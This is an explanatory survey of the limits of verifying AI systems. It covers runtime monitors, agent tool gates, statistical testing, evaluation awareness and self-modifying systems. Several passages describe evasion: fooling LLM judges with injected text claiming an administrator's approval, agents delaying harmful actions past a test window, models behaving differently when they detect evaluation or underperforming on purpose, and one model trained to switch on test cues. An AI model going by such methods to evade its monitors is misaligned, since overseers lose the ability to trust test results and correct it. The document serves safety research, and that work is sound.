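Safety can be easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define exactly which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car never touches a pedestrian" is clear enough to formalise in a model of the road. Dickson's objection still applies, because the proof covers only the modelled road and today's self-driving cars come with no guarantee against crashing.

Deception ranks lower because it depends on what a system takes to be true. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a rule against giving advice the AI "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which is difficult for black-box models, and that a rule against lying raises similar problems. In some cases developers can use a narrower rule, such as requiring that whenever an agent reports in a fixed format that it ran a test, a protected log contains a record of that test.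 This would catch one important kind of false report, but not an agent that chose to run a misleading test.

Harm in general is the hardest to rule out by proof, even though it has a formal definition, because a chatbot's advice can affect almost any part of a person's life. A developer could still prove that a medical device never exceeds a certain dose, or that a robot arm stops when someone opens its cage. Each rule covers one way of hurting people, which someone has to identify before a developer can prove that the system avoids it.

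## Stopping forbidden actions while the system runs

A switch on a robot arm's cage can cut the power when someone opens the door, whatever the control program was about to do, so stopping the arm requires no proof about the program. The software counterpart is a runtime monitor, which watches a running program and blocks a forbidden action when the program attempts it. Neither the halting problem nor Rice's theorem rules out such a monitor, because it only has to recognise an attempt as it happens, not predict whether the program will ever make one.

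### A monitor on HaltHarm

HaltHarm, the program at the centre of the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, simulates a machine T on an input I and then calls HarmHumans(). No algorithm can predict for every T and I whether it will do harm. Now suppose that every call HaltHarm makes to the outside world has to pass through a monitor with one forbidden name on its list:

1. HaltHarm simulates T on I. The simulation only changes numbers in memory, so the monitor has nothing to check.
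2. If T never halts, HaltHarm never gets as far as making a call. The monitor stays idle forever and nobody is hurt.
3. If T halts, HaltHarm calls HarmHumans(). The monitor finds the name on its list, refuses the call and stops the program.

No one is harmed in either case, and the monitor doesn't need to determine in advance whether T halts. A refusal reveals that T has halted, but running T would have revealed that too. The monitor therefore does not solve the halting problem, so the proof by contradiction does not apply to it.

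Self-reference doesn't defeat the monitor either. A program can contain the monitor's entire code, but the monitor makes no prediction about the program's behavior for the program to contradict. It only checks each call when the program attempts it, and blocks the call if it is forbidden.

Stopping forbidden actions at runtime is consistent with the theorem because, as Pérez-Acle notes, a monitor changes a program's execution instead of classifying the unmodified program. The Control function of Alfonseca and colleagues must use a prediction to allow or disable a whole run, whereas a monitor lets every run begin and removes only the forbidden step. The theorem also does not rule out "tripwires", which shut a system down if it becomes too dangerous and which their 2016 preprint lists among the control methods Bostrom had proposed.

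The interpreter without an OPEN instruction works like a monitor that always blocks one operation. A monitor can also be more selective, because its decisions can depend on what the program did earlier in the run.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies this method can enforce. In one of his examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and changes to 1 when the program reads a file. The monitor stops the program if it tries to send a message while the bit is 1.

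Such a monitor can observe only what the program has done so far in the current run, not later steps or other possible runs. Schneider derives from this that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Later steps must not be able to undo a violation, because the program might stop before it reaches them. And every run that breaks the rule must do so within a finite number of steps. Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties in the formal sense, so such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

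"Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, unlike "never open the safe." A customer who has waited a million steps, or a billion, may still get an answer at the next step, so a monitor never observes a violation that would justify intervening. If the operator sets a deadline of 1,000 steps, a monitor can observe when it is missed. Schneider points out that a monitor can formally enforce a deadline in steps, because a stopped program takes no more of them, but not a deadline in seconds, because the monitor cannot stop time. Stopping the program leaves the customer without an answer under either kind of deadline.

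A monitor also cannot enforce the rule "the output never depends on the secret," but for a different reason. Suppose the secret bit is 1 and a program publishes 0. This is a leak if the program would have published 1 had the bit been 0, but not if it would have published 0 either way. The monitor observes the same run in both cases. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as the one against sending after reading, but that rule also stops a program that reads a private file and then sends an unrelated message.

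Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 covers verification of the same three requirements. It combines the earlier results on whether an algorithm can confirm violations or compliance, and the table lists these results next to what a monitor can enforce.

| Requirement | Violation semi-decidable? | Compliance semi-decidable? | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No | Yes, by refusing the operation |
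| Output never depends on the secret | No | No | Only through a stricter rule |
| Every request eventually gets an answer | No | No | Only through a stricter rule, such as a deadline in steps |

The column on violations is the important one for a monitor. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) proves that violations are semi-decidable for every rule a monitor can enforce, so a monitor cannot exactly enforce a rule with a "no" in that column. A "no" under compliance does not rule out enforcement, because a monitor never has to establish that a program will obey the rule forever.

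### Checking, monitoring or rewriting a program

Hamlen and colleagues compare monitoring with two methods applied before a program runs. Static analysis accepts or rejects the program without changing it, like the verifiers discussed so far, and can enforce exactly the decidable properties. Program rewriting changes the program so that it is guaranteed to comply with the policy.

For example, a rule might forbid a program from ever writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. If the boot sector is modeled as the first 512 cells of memory, no static analysis can decide for every program whether it will ever write there, but a monitor only has to check whether the address of each write is below 512. In theory, monitoring can enforce everything that static analysis can, since a monitor could run the whole analysis at the program's first step.

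In practice, static analysis still has advantages. A monitor slows the program down, and it may detect a violation only after the program has done most of its work. If it stops an agent halfway through moving a company's files, for example, somebody has to work out where each file is. Static analysis would have rejected the program before it moved any of them.

Rewriting a program can enforce some rules that a monitor cannot. Suppose a directory contains a file whose existence is secret. A rewriter can change a program so that whenever it lists the directory's contents, the result omits that file. The program's output then cannot depend on the secret, and a program that would have ignored the file anyway behaves exactly as before. This works without anyone having to determine which programs would have leaked the secret.

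A monitor can't do the same by running two copies of the program, one with the secret file and one without, and comparing their outputs. The copies may produce the same output at different speeds, so the monitor might have to wait indefinitely for the slower one. In Pérez-Acle's simulations on random programs, a test that compared the two outputs after 1,024 steps wrongly rejected 5,433 compliant programs. Each published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at a speed that depended on the secret.

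Rewriting programs also has limits. Hamlen and colleagues prove that any rewriter that makes every program halt on at least one input will also change the set of inputs on which some already compliant program halts.

### Gates in front of an agent's tools

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. A gate checks each call to a tool, such as sending an email or transferring money, before the call takes effect. It can allow the call, block it or substitute another. Ray concludes that a gate can enforce a rule without ever interfering with an agent that follows it if and only if the rule is a safety property, at least one sequence of calls satisfies it, and the gate can recognise from the calls so far whether the agent has broken it.

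Ray's example is an assistant that handles email and payments. Suppose the assistant may transfer at most £500 a day to any one recipient. The gate tracks each recipient's daily total, so if a recipient has already received £450 that day, the gate allows a transfer of £50 and blocks one of £100. To enforce "send nothing after the user revokes access", the gate only has to record whether the user has revoked access.

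Ray's gate has to decide on each call as the agent makes it, so it cannot enforce "a confirmation eventually follows every payment". If it allows a payment, the money is gone even if the confirmation never comes, and if it blocks the payment, it may be stopping an agent that would have confirmed. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem. Developers can often reverse the order instead, because "no payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property that a gate can enforce.

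Analysing the rules themselves can bring undecidability back. Ray considers whether a set of rules can ever block anything, a basic check for mistakes. If the rules can increase, decrease and test for zero two counters, no algorithm can answer this for every set of rules, because such rules can simulate any computer. If the counters only go up and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number, then under a few further restrictions the question is decidable with a polynomial amount of memory. Spending caps and rate limits fit within these restrictions.

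#### When the gate relies on a judge

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate always evaluates the conditions in its rules correctly. That is reasonable for "the total is above £500", but not for "this email contains personal data", which the gate has to refer to a fallible judge, usually another language model. Such judges are easy to mislead. Ray added 16 tokens to the judges' input, suggesting that an administrator had already approved the request. With the blocking threshold unchanged, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

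Ray also ran an agent on 949 tasks in which an attacker tried to hijack it. 45 attacks succeeded without a gate and 4 with a gate that used a small judge, but that gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A gate with a larger judge blocked 12% of calls and hardly affected task completion, but 30 attacks still succeeded, a reduction too small to be statistically significant. Blocking a call also changes what the agent tries next, sometimes for the worse. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the gate with the larger judge prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only with the gate.

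Gates may not always need this much computation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates made of short Python checks on a tool call's arguments and the current state of a database, without a judge model. On the paper's benchmark, these checks could raise the share of tasks an agent completed, because the calls they blocked would have silently corrupted the database and made the task impossible to finish. If ordinary code can look up the facts a rule depends on, it seems better to leave the language model out of the gate.

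### Replacing outputs that a judge rejects

Melo and colleagues propose a monitor for a model's answers. It uses the judge J from their proof, which accepts or rejects each output:

1. Run the model on the input and hold back its output.
2. Run J on the input and the output.
3. If J accepts, release the output. If J rejects, release a prepared output that J is known to accept, such as a polite refusal.

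The combined system releases only outputs that pass J, whatever the model contains. This is true even for the adversarial model M′, which defeats any verifier by doing the opposite of the verifier's verdict. M′ can still produce an output that J rejects, but the user never receives it.

Running J takes extra computation, and the system is somewhat less useful whenever the prepared output replaces a real one. Both the model and J must be certain to halt, so an agent that calls the model in a loop also needs a step limit. Even then, J checks each answer separately, so an agent could send someone ten messages, each with a harmless-looking piece of code, that together make up a harmful program. J would have to check the whole conversation to catch this.

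The scheme also assumes a correct judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining one is the main difficulty in practice. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful material from harmless.

### The conditions a monitor depends on

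The monitor on HaltHarm works partly because the example is convenient. HarmHumans() has a name, there is only one way to call it, and blocking the call has no downside. Anyone building a real monitor has to ensure that each of these conditions holds.

**The action must be recognisable when the system takes it.** The command that raises the dam gate is the same whether or not a family is camping below, so a monitor that checks only the command cannot distinguish a harmful release from a harmless one. Even a technical term such as "send" may cover more than it seems to. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some "buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition of sending has to include them all.

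**Every channel must pass through a monitor that the system cannot alter.** Monitoring each agent separately can miss violations. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from sending data out after reading a private file. If one agent reads the file and passes the contents to another, which sends them out, neither has broken the rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, a system that tracks such dependencies between agents. Channels that operators believe are closed may also be open. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

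**Blocking an action must itself be safe.** Hamlen and colleagues observe that a monitor able only to stop programs cannot enforce a rule that a program must keep running. Doing nothing is usually an acceptable fallback for an email assistant, but blocking the command to raise the dam's gate in a storm could be the most dangerous choice.

A monitor must intervene before the damage is irreversible, and Hamlen and colleagues show that this requirement can bring back the halting problem. In their example, a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next one. The rule is that no program may use the resource after announcing that it has finished. A monitor can detect a violation when the program uses the resource again, but by then another program may be using it too. To prevent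 this, the monitor would have to block the announcement whenever the program would later use the resource again, and no algorithm can predict that for every program.

When an AI agent asks to upload a program to somebody else's server, its monitor can refuse the upload but can't stop the program afterward. The monitor would have to determine in advance whether the program will eventually do harm, and no general method can do this for arbitrary code. The operator can forbid all such uploads, or allow only programs that come with a proof of safety, but either policy will block some harmless programs.

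## Using tests and probabilities instead of proof

When an agent asks to upload a program to somebody else's server, its operator can test the program and accept a small chance of being wrong, rather than forbid the upload or demand a proof that it is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that a small error rate may be the best anyone can achieve.

But "a small chance of being wrong" can mean that a verifier flips coins, so that it has some chance of error on each program, or that it is right about most programs and wrong about the rest. Undecidability rules out the first kind of verifier but not the second.

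### A verifier that flips coins

Suppose a verifier uses coin flips and gives the right answer with probability at least two-thirds on every program. That sounds like a modest demand, and anyone could make errors rarer by running the verifier many times and taking a majority vote. Pérez-Acle proves that no such verifier exists for an undecidable property, because one could turn it into a verifier that uses no coins:

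1. For s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, list all 2^s possible sequences of s coin flips.
2. Run the verifier for s steps on each sequence. Record the share of sequences on which it has answered "safe" and the share on which it has answered "unsafe".
3. Stop as soon as either share exceeds one half, and output that answer.

As s grows, the share for the right answer approaches at least two-thirds, so it eventually passes one half, while the share for the wrong answer never exceeds one-third. The procedure therefore always stops with the right answer, which is impossible if the property is undecidable. The same argument works for any success probability above one half. The procedure would be far too slow to use in practice, but undecidability rules out slow procedures too.

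Random coin flips don't help a gatekeeper that must never admit an unsafe program. If some sequence of flips would lead it to admit a program, a gatekeeper that doesn't use randomness can search for that sequence and admit the same program.

### Are most programs easy?

The alternative is to accept errors on some programs, which is attractive if the hard ones are rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, proved that hard programs are rare in one common model, where a Turing machine's tape has a left edge and a machine that tries to move past it stops working. If every rule table with n states is equally likely, a simple algorithm can decide halting for a share of machines that approaches 100% as n grows.

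The algorithm runs the machine for at most n steps and gives an answer if the machine halts or falls off the tape before it returns to an earlier state. This nearly always works, because a large random machine keeps entering new states at first. Each new state's rule is equally likely to move the machine left or right, so its position follows a random walk. George Pólya proved that such a walk reaches the edge with probability 1.

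Almost every program in this model is easy because it breaks almost at once. The argument fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, and Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the model unsatisfactory. For two-way tapes they found only a much smaller easy group, the roughly 13.5% of large machines with no rule leading to the halting state. They also point out that almost every C++ program would be trivial if texts that fail to compile counted as programs.

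Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, proved nearly the opposite for "optimal" programming languages. In an optimal language, the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one in any other language. Any algorithm for the halting problem in such a language, randomized or not, has an error rate that stays above some positive constant however long the programs become, counting a missing answer as an error.

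The proof uses compression to derive a contradiction. Suppose an algorithm erred on only a tiny share of the programs of up to n bits. Counting its "halts" answers would give nearly the right number of halting programs, and the correction could be described in noticeably fewer than n bits. Anyone with the exact number could run all the programs until that many had halted, then choose a string that none of them had output. That string would have a description of at most n bits, even though no program of up to n bits produces it.

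The theorem doesn't give a figure for the error rate, which might be tiny. But the two results together show that whether "most programs are easy" depends on how the programs are written and sampled, so the claim needs evidence for the programs people want to run.

### Choosing an error rate for halting

In *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*, Calude and Dumitrescu describe two tests that let the user choose the error rate. The first requires the distribution of running times among programs that halt. For an error rate of 1%, the user finds the time within which 99% of those programs stop and runs the new program for that long. If it is still running at the end, the user declares that it never halts.

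The second test is for users who do not know the distribution, and it estimates the cut-off from a sample. For an error rate of 1%, a margin of half a percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula requires a sample of 59,915 halting programs. The cut-off is the running time of the 300th slowest program in the sample.

The 1% is the share of halting programs that the test misjudges, so a verdict of "never halts" can be wrong much more often than that. If 990 out of 1,000 programs halt, the test misjudges about ten of them and correctly reports the ten that run forever, so about half of its "never halts" verdicts are wrong. The guarantee also assumes that the sample and the new program come from the same population. That is hard to arrange because someone has to wait for a program to halt before including it in the sample, and the slowest programs are the easiest to miss.

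### Testing 2.2 million random programs

Pérez-Acle measured how well a time-limited test works in a small programming language. He generated 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions, and ran each one for a fixed number of steps to see whether it opened the safe. About 1.6% of the programs were unsafe.

A test of 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24. For programs with 24 instructions, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9% and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. A test of 64 steps missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Unsafe programs typically open the safe between the second and sixth steps.

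However, no fixed test length works for every program. A program in this language can count down from a number d and open the safe at step 2d + 3, so one that starts at 63 opens it at step 129, just after a 128-step test ends. The random programs could load only the numbers 0 to 7, and a simple countdown from 7 ends at step 17. This restriction probably helps explain why long delays were so rare.

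Results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle tried eight gatekeepers with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against a program that consulted the gatekeeper and did the opposite. The gatekeeper that simulated the program for the whole time limit was always right. The other seven, including one that simulated it for half the limit, were always wrong.

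The Goldbach program was not aimed at any gatekeeper, but it passed tests of up to a million steps, during which it checked every even number up to 2,000,004. A similar program that relied on the false claim that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001.

### Does a trained system resemble a random program?

Pérez-Acle warns that his figures do not estimate how deployed agents behave, because he chose instructions uniformly at random. One important difference is that developers train a model until it does well on their tests, which removes only the failures those tests reveal. In the simulation, discarding every program that fails an 8-step test would leave fewer unsafe programs, but all of them would first act unsafely after step 8.

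An AI agent that writes code can also delay a harmful action on purpose. It can defeat any test that ends this month by adding a line that waits until next month, and it can do this without solving any hard problem in computability. Typical-case results are therefore reasonable support for testing ordinary code whose author was not trying to beat the test, but very weak support for trusting code from a system that might be trying to.

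### The rule of three

A different approach is to treat each use of a system as an event that may go wrong and estimate how often that happens. This requires no assumption about how the system works inside.

Suppose the system fails each test independently with probability p. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This is about 5% if p is 3/n, and less if p is higher. After n passes and no failures, statisticians therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a certain complication can conclude only that its risk is below about 1%.

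Rice's theorem doesn't conflict with this bound, because the bound covers a failure rate rather than every possible input and has some chance of being wrong. The difficulty is the number of tests required. If an AI system passes a million tests without a failure, the bound on its failure rate is about three in a million. At a billion actions a day, that still allows 3,000 failures a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies a failure rate by the volume of use to convert test results into expected incidents. Supporting a rate of one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure, and even that rate means about one failure a day.

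The figure of 3,000 is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in later decisions out of caution can backfire. Suppose an old system has failed 10 times in 10,000 uses, while a new one has passed all 1,000 of its tests. The 95% upper limits are about 0.17% for the old system and 0.3% for the new one. Choosing the system with the lower limit means keeping the one that is known to fail, merely because it has a longer record. The paper recommends expressing existing knowledge of the risk as a probability distribution and using the whole range of uncertainty in the decision.

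#### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strongly a clean result favours a lower rate of harm over a higher one, for an example set of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. Suppose a developer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A clean run reduces the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, that probability falls only to about 44%.

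Better-targeted tests can provide far more evidence. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Their failure against a new model would provide as much evidence that it is acceptable as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts in the harder case. But if they succeed against 90% of both kinds, their failure provides no evidence either way. Evaluators therefore need to know the attack's success rate on acceptable models as well as dangerous ones, and for a rare catastrophic harm there may be no confirmed dangerous model to try it on.

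### Tests have to resemble use

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent and come from the same range of situations as real use. A fixed list of prompts meets neither condition very well. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so a model can refuse a dangerous request once and comply when it is repeated. A prompt that produces a failure once in a hundred tries has a 99% chance of passing a single test. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sent the same prompts to models many times and found that estimated failure rates started near zero and levelled off only after a moderate number of repetitions. Repetition improves the estimate for those prompts but gives no information about prompts missing from the list.

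A model's failure rate also depends on what users ask it. If someone publishes a request that gets past the model's safeguards, thousands of others may copy it, and the failure rate can jump overnight even though the model has not changed.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to avoid the need for billions of tests. It estimates how likely each query in a smaller set is to produce the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to the worst ones likely to appear at a larger scale. This can reveal a growing risk before anyone observes a failure. But the extrapolation assumes that the extreme cases follow a particular kind of distribution and that past queries represent future ones.

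### When a model can tell a test from real use

Random sampling protects against many unknown weaknesses, because a system that often fails in use will often fail on a random sample of that use. The protection disappears if the system can distinguish the sample from actual use.

Even a slight difference between test inputs and real inputs can hide a serious failure. Suppose that 2% of real inputs have a feature that no test input has, such as a genuine customer number, and that the inputs are otherwise alike. Someone shown equal numbers of test and real inputs could correctly tell which was which at most 51% of the time. Yet a model that misbehaved exactly when an input had this feature would pass every test, however many were run, and then fail on 20 million of every billion real inputs.

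*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) simulates an extreme case in which an agent has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge during evaluation, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. A second takes the safe route when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Over 100,000 evaluation runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. Based on the evaluation runs, the usual 95% upper limit on the second agent's failure rate would have been about 0.014%.

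Santos-Grueiro also proves a general theorem. It assumes that evaluators observe only finitely many interactions, that a system's behaviour may depend on signs of being evaluated, and that two systems with different aims behave identically in everything the evaluators observe. No test of that behaviour can then tell the two apart. This conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption. Like Agarwal's finite-query theorem, it limits what evaluators can learn from a system's answers alone. It does not show that any existing model has hidden aims, and Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that it is not a universal impossibility result.

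The same paper proves, more reassuringly, that a system's behaviour can differ between tests and use only to the extent that its inputs reveal whether it is being tested. If an input carries I nats of information about this, the probability of any behaviour differs between tests and use by at most √(2I). In the customer-number example, I is about 0.007, so the bound allows a gap of 12 percentage points. The bound guarantees a gap below one in a million only if I is below 5 × 10^−13. It can therefore support claims about common failures, but a developer could hardly make tests realistic enough to support claims about very rare ones.

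#### Evidence from language models

Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. On new prompts with the original announcements, the model chose the right label every time. When he reworded the announcements, it chose the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases and produced the "comply" label only once. The model had learned to recognise a particular wording rather than evaluations in general. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can make a model switch its behaviour in this way, but it does not show that they do so by accident.

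Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues that is closer to the practical worry. It found that models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Their scores may have improved partly because they had learned what a test looks like, though these models too had received special training. Kaur also cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. She adds that if a model adopts one strategy for a whole evaluation, further tests reveal little, because every result depends on the same initial guess.

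Developers can make it harder for a system to detect a test by running it on copies of real requests and blocking its actions. The first input is then identical to one from real use, so it contains no sign of the test. This works well for a system that gives a single answer. But when an agent sends an email, a missing or invented reply may allow it to detect the test.

### When one failure cannot be undone

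Statistical evidence suits harms that are fairly common and repairable. If a customer-service system gives one wrong refund in 10,000, its owner can estimate the cost, correct the mistakes and test an improved version.

If a single failure would be irreversible, the chance of any failure matters more than the average number of failures. For a system that will act N times, that chance is at most about N times its failure rate, so n tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 3N/n. Keeping this limit at 1% requires 300 tests for every future action. A system that will make 100 critical decisions therefore needs 30,000 realistic tests, which may be feasible, but one that will take a billion potentially catastrophic actions needs 300 billion.

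Gradual release, in which developers start with a few users and expand if nothing goes wrong, cannot provide the missing assurance of safety. Every early real use carries the risk that the trial is supposed to measure, and developers cannot learn from a first failure if nobody recovers from it.

Testers can instead count warning signs that are more frequent and less harmful than the disaster. Kaur notes that a stricter scoring rule, which also flags borderline answers, raises the measured rate and can make a rare category frequent enough to test for. But these counts are informative about the disaster only if the warning signs usually come before it.

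Separate layers of protection can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden action in fewer than one in a million uses, and a monitor misses fewer than one in a thousand attempts. Three million tests in which the model attempts no forbidden action, and 3,000 attempts all caught by the monitor, would support both figures together with at least 90% confidence. If the two kinds of failure are independent, a forbidden action gets through less than once in a billion uses. Supporting that claim by testing the complete system would take three billion tests.

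Combining the two results assumes that the model and the monitor fail independently. An input that confuses the model may confuse the monitor too, especially if both are language models with similar training. A strategic system might make an attempt only when it expects the monitor to miss it. In that case, the monitor's record on the 3,000 trial attempts is weak evidence of how it would perform on real ones, and the tests support only the model's own limit of one in a million.

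## Verifying systems that rewrite themselves or supervise one another

A proof about an AI system applies to the code that was examined, so it may stop applying if the system edits that code or trains and launches a replacement. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that this rules out lasting guarantees for any truly general system, meaning one that is Turing-complete and can modify itself without restriction. He also argues that having other AI systems supervise it doesn't help.

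### Will the next version be safe?

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as an operator Φ, an algorithm that takes the text of any program and always returns the text of its next version. Safety is a semantic property of programs. He places three conditions on Φ:

- If two programs compute the same thing, so do their next versions.
- The program that never returns anything is unsafe, and so is its next version.
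- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

A program is "stable" if it and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. Under these conditions, stability depends only on what a program computes, so it is a semantic property. It is also non-trivial, because some programs are stable, such as the one that never returns anything, and others are not, such as the safe program with an unsafe next version. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is stable.

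This proof is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita's own example contradicts the stronger conclusion he draws from it, that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe even if we know the current one is. In the example, "safe" means returning an answer on every input, and Φ produces a version that answers on no input except possibly 0. Every next version is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is always right. Stability is undecidable here only because no algorithm can tell whether the current version is safe, which he assumes we already know in his stronger conclusion.

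The claim does hold for some other operators. Suppose the next version runs the current one on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it outputs 1, and only then answers. For any machine M, one can write a current version that outputs 1 on input n if M halts within n steps, and 0 otherwise. This version always answers, so it is safe. The next version is safe exactly when M halts, and no algorithm can determine that for every M.

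Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes, so only narrow AI can be certified safe forever. A counterexample shows this is wrong. Suppose each new version adds 1 to every output of the current version, except that it runs forever if the current version outputs 0 on input 0. If "safe" again means always answering, this operator meets all three conditions, because the program that always outputs 0 is safe and its next version is not. But if the starting program always outputs 1, its successors always output 2, 3, 4 and so on. No two of them compute the same thing, yet a short proof by induction shows they are all safe. The theorem rules out an algorithm that is right about every starting program, but developers need a proof only about the one they start with.

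Developers can also choose the operator. Suppose an agent may rewrite itself as often as it likes, but every version runs on the interpreter without an OPEN instruction. Each version may compute something new, but none can open the safe. No safe program then has an unsafe next version, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the operator Φ can avoid the theorem but sacrifice some capacity for self-improvement, though in this case the agent loses only the ability to open the safe.

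### A guarantee for every finite computer

Melo and colleagues hoped to avoid undecidability by restricting AI systems to finite machines that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita grants that safety is decidable for one fixed finite system, though perhaps only with an impractical amount of computation. But he argues that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee covering every finite configuration it might become, and that a 1950 theorem by the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot rules out such a guarantee.

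Trakhtenbrot's theorem is about first-order logic, a formal language for sentences such as "every computer has a link to some other computer". A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a network of computers and its links. According to the theorem, whether a sentence is true in every finite structure is not even semi-decidable.

The proof encodes runs of a Turing machine M as structures. For each M, there is a sentence stating that a structure is a complete record of M's run, in which every step follows from the one before and the last reaches the halting state. If M halts, this record is a finite structure that makes the sentence true. If M never halts, no finite structure makes it true, so its negation is true in all of them. An algorithm that could confirm every sentence true in all finite structures could therefore confirm non-halting for every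 machine that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

The result depends on the structures having no size limit. Under any fixed memory limit, the question is decidable, though checking every configuration would still take far too long.

The theorem also covers arbitrary sentences, but a developer has to prove only one specification. The proof about the interpreter without OPEN does not depend on memory size, so it holds for every finite computer that runs the interpreter correctly.

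### Checking again after every change

An operator could check each new version as it appears instead of certifying all future versions in advance. Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking takes time. If a new version starts work before the check ends, it operates uncertified in the meantime. The operator can avoid this by keeping the new version switched off until it passes, but this delays every improvement.

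An evolving system could also pass every round of tests without ever being safe. Suppose the testers try inputs 0 to t on version t. Each version could behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. Gumbau Mezquita proves that a system can evade any checker this way if the checker examines only a finite list of inputs fixed in advance and approves whatever behaves well on them.

The evasion works only if the system's changes fit the list. In his construction, the system misbehaves on every input outside the list, so a single unannounced test would expose it. A system that misbehaved on only one input would be much harder to catch.

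He extends the result to all verifiers by arguing that no algorithm can finish inspecting infinitely many inputs. Like Agarwal's finite-query theorem, this argument does not account for methods that read the code, such as bound propagation.

### Supervisors for supervisors

Many proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on other AI systems to supervise it. In one of them, two models debate a question in front of a judge. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a chain of supervisors can never end:

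1. A supervisor weaker than the system it checks examines only part of that system's behaviour, so some harmful changes will escape it.
2. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this must be a general AI itself, Turing-complete and able to modify itself.
3. Nobody can certify that such a supervisor will keep working correctly, so it needs a supervisor too.
4. Every finite chain therefore has an uncertified system at the top, and an infinite chain never reaches a certified one.

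The argument fails because a supervisor does not have to be as powerful as the system it checks. A small proof checker, for example, can check proofs about much more complicated programs. A supervisor also does not have to modify itself, although Gumbau Mezquita's theorem assumes that it does. People can verify a fixed checker once, and the chain then ends at the checker and the few things it relies on, such as the hardware.

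The argument is more persuasive if the top supervisor is a large trained model that judges whether another system's conduct is acceptable. Nobody can currently prove that its judgement is sound, so every assurance from the chain depends on an unproved assumption. This version of Yampolskiy's regress doesn't need an undecidability theorem, and it doesn't rule out that additional supervisors make failures much rarer.

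### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a system that rewrites itself only after finding a proof that it should. He called it a Gödel machine. One part of its program deals with the outside world while another searches for proofs. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function, which is a formal measure of what it is meant to achieve. It then improves itself as follows:

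1. The searcher goes through possible proofs one after another.
2. It looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.
3. If it finds one, the machine installs the new program. This may replace any part of the old one, including the searcher.

The machine compares a rewrite with further searching to avoid making a small improvement that would block a better one later. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some improvements may have no proof, and the machine will never make those.

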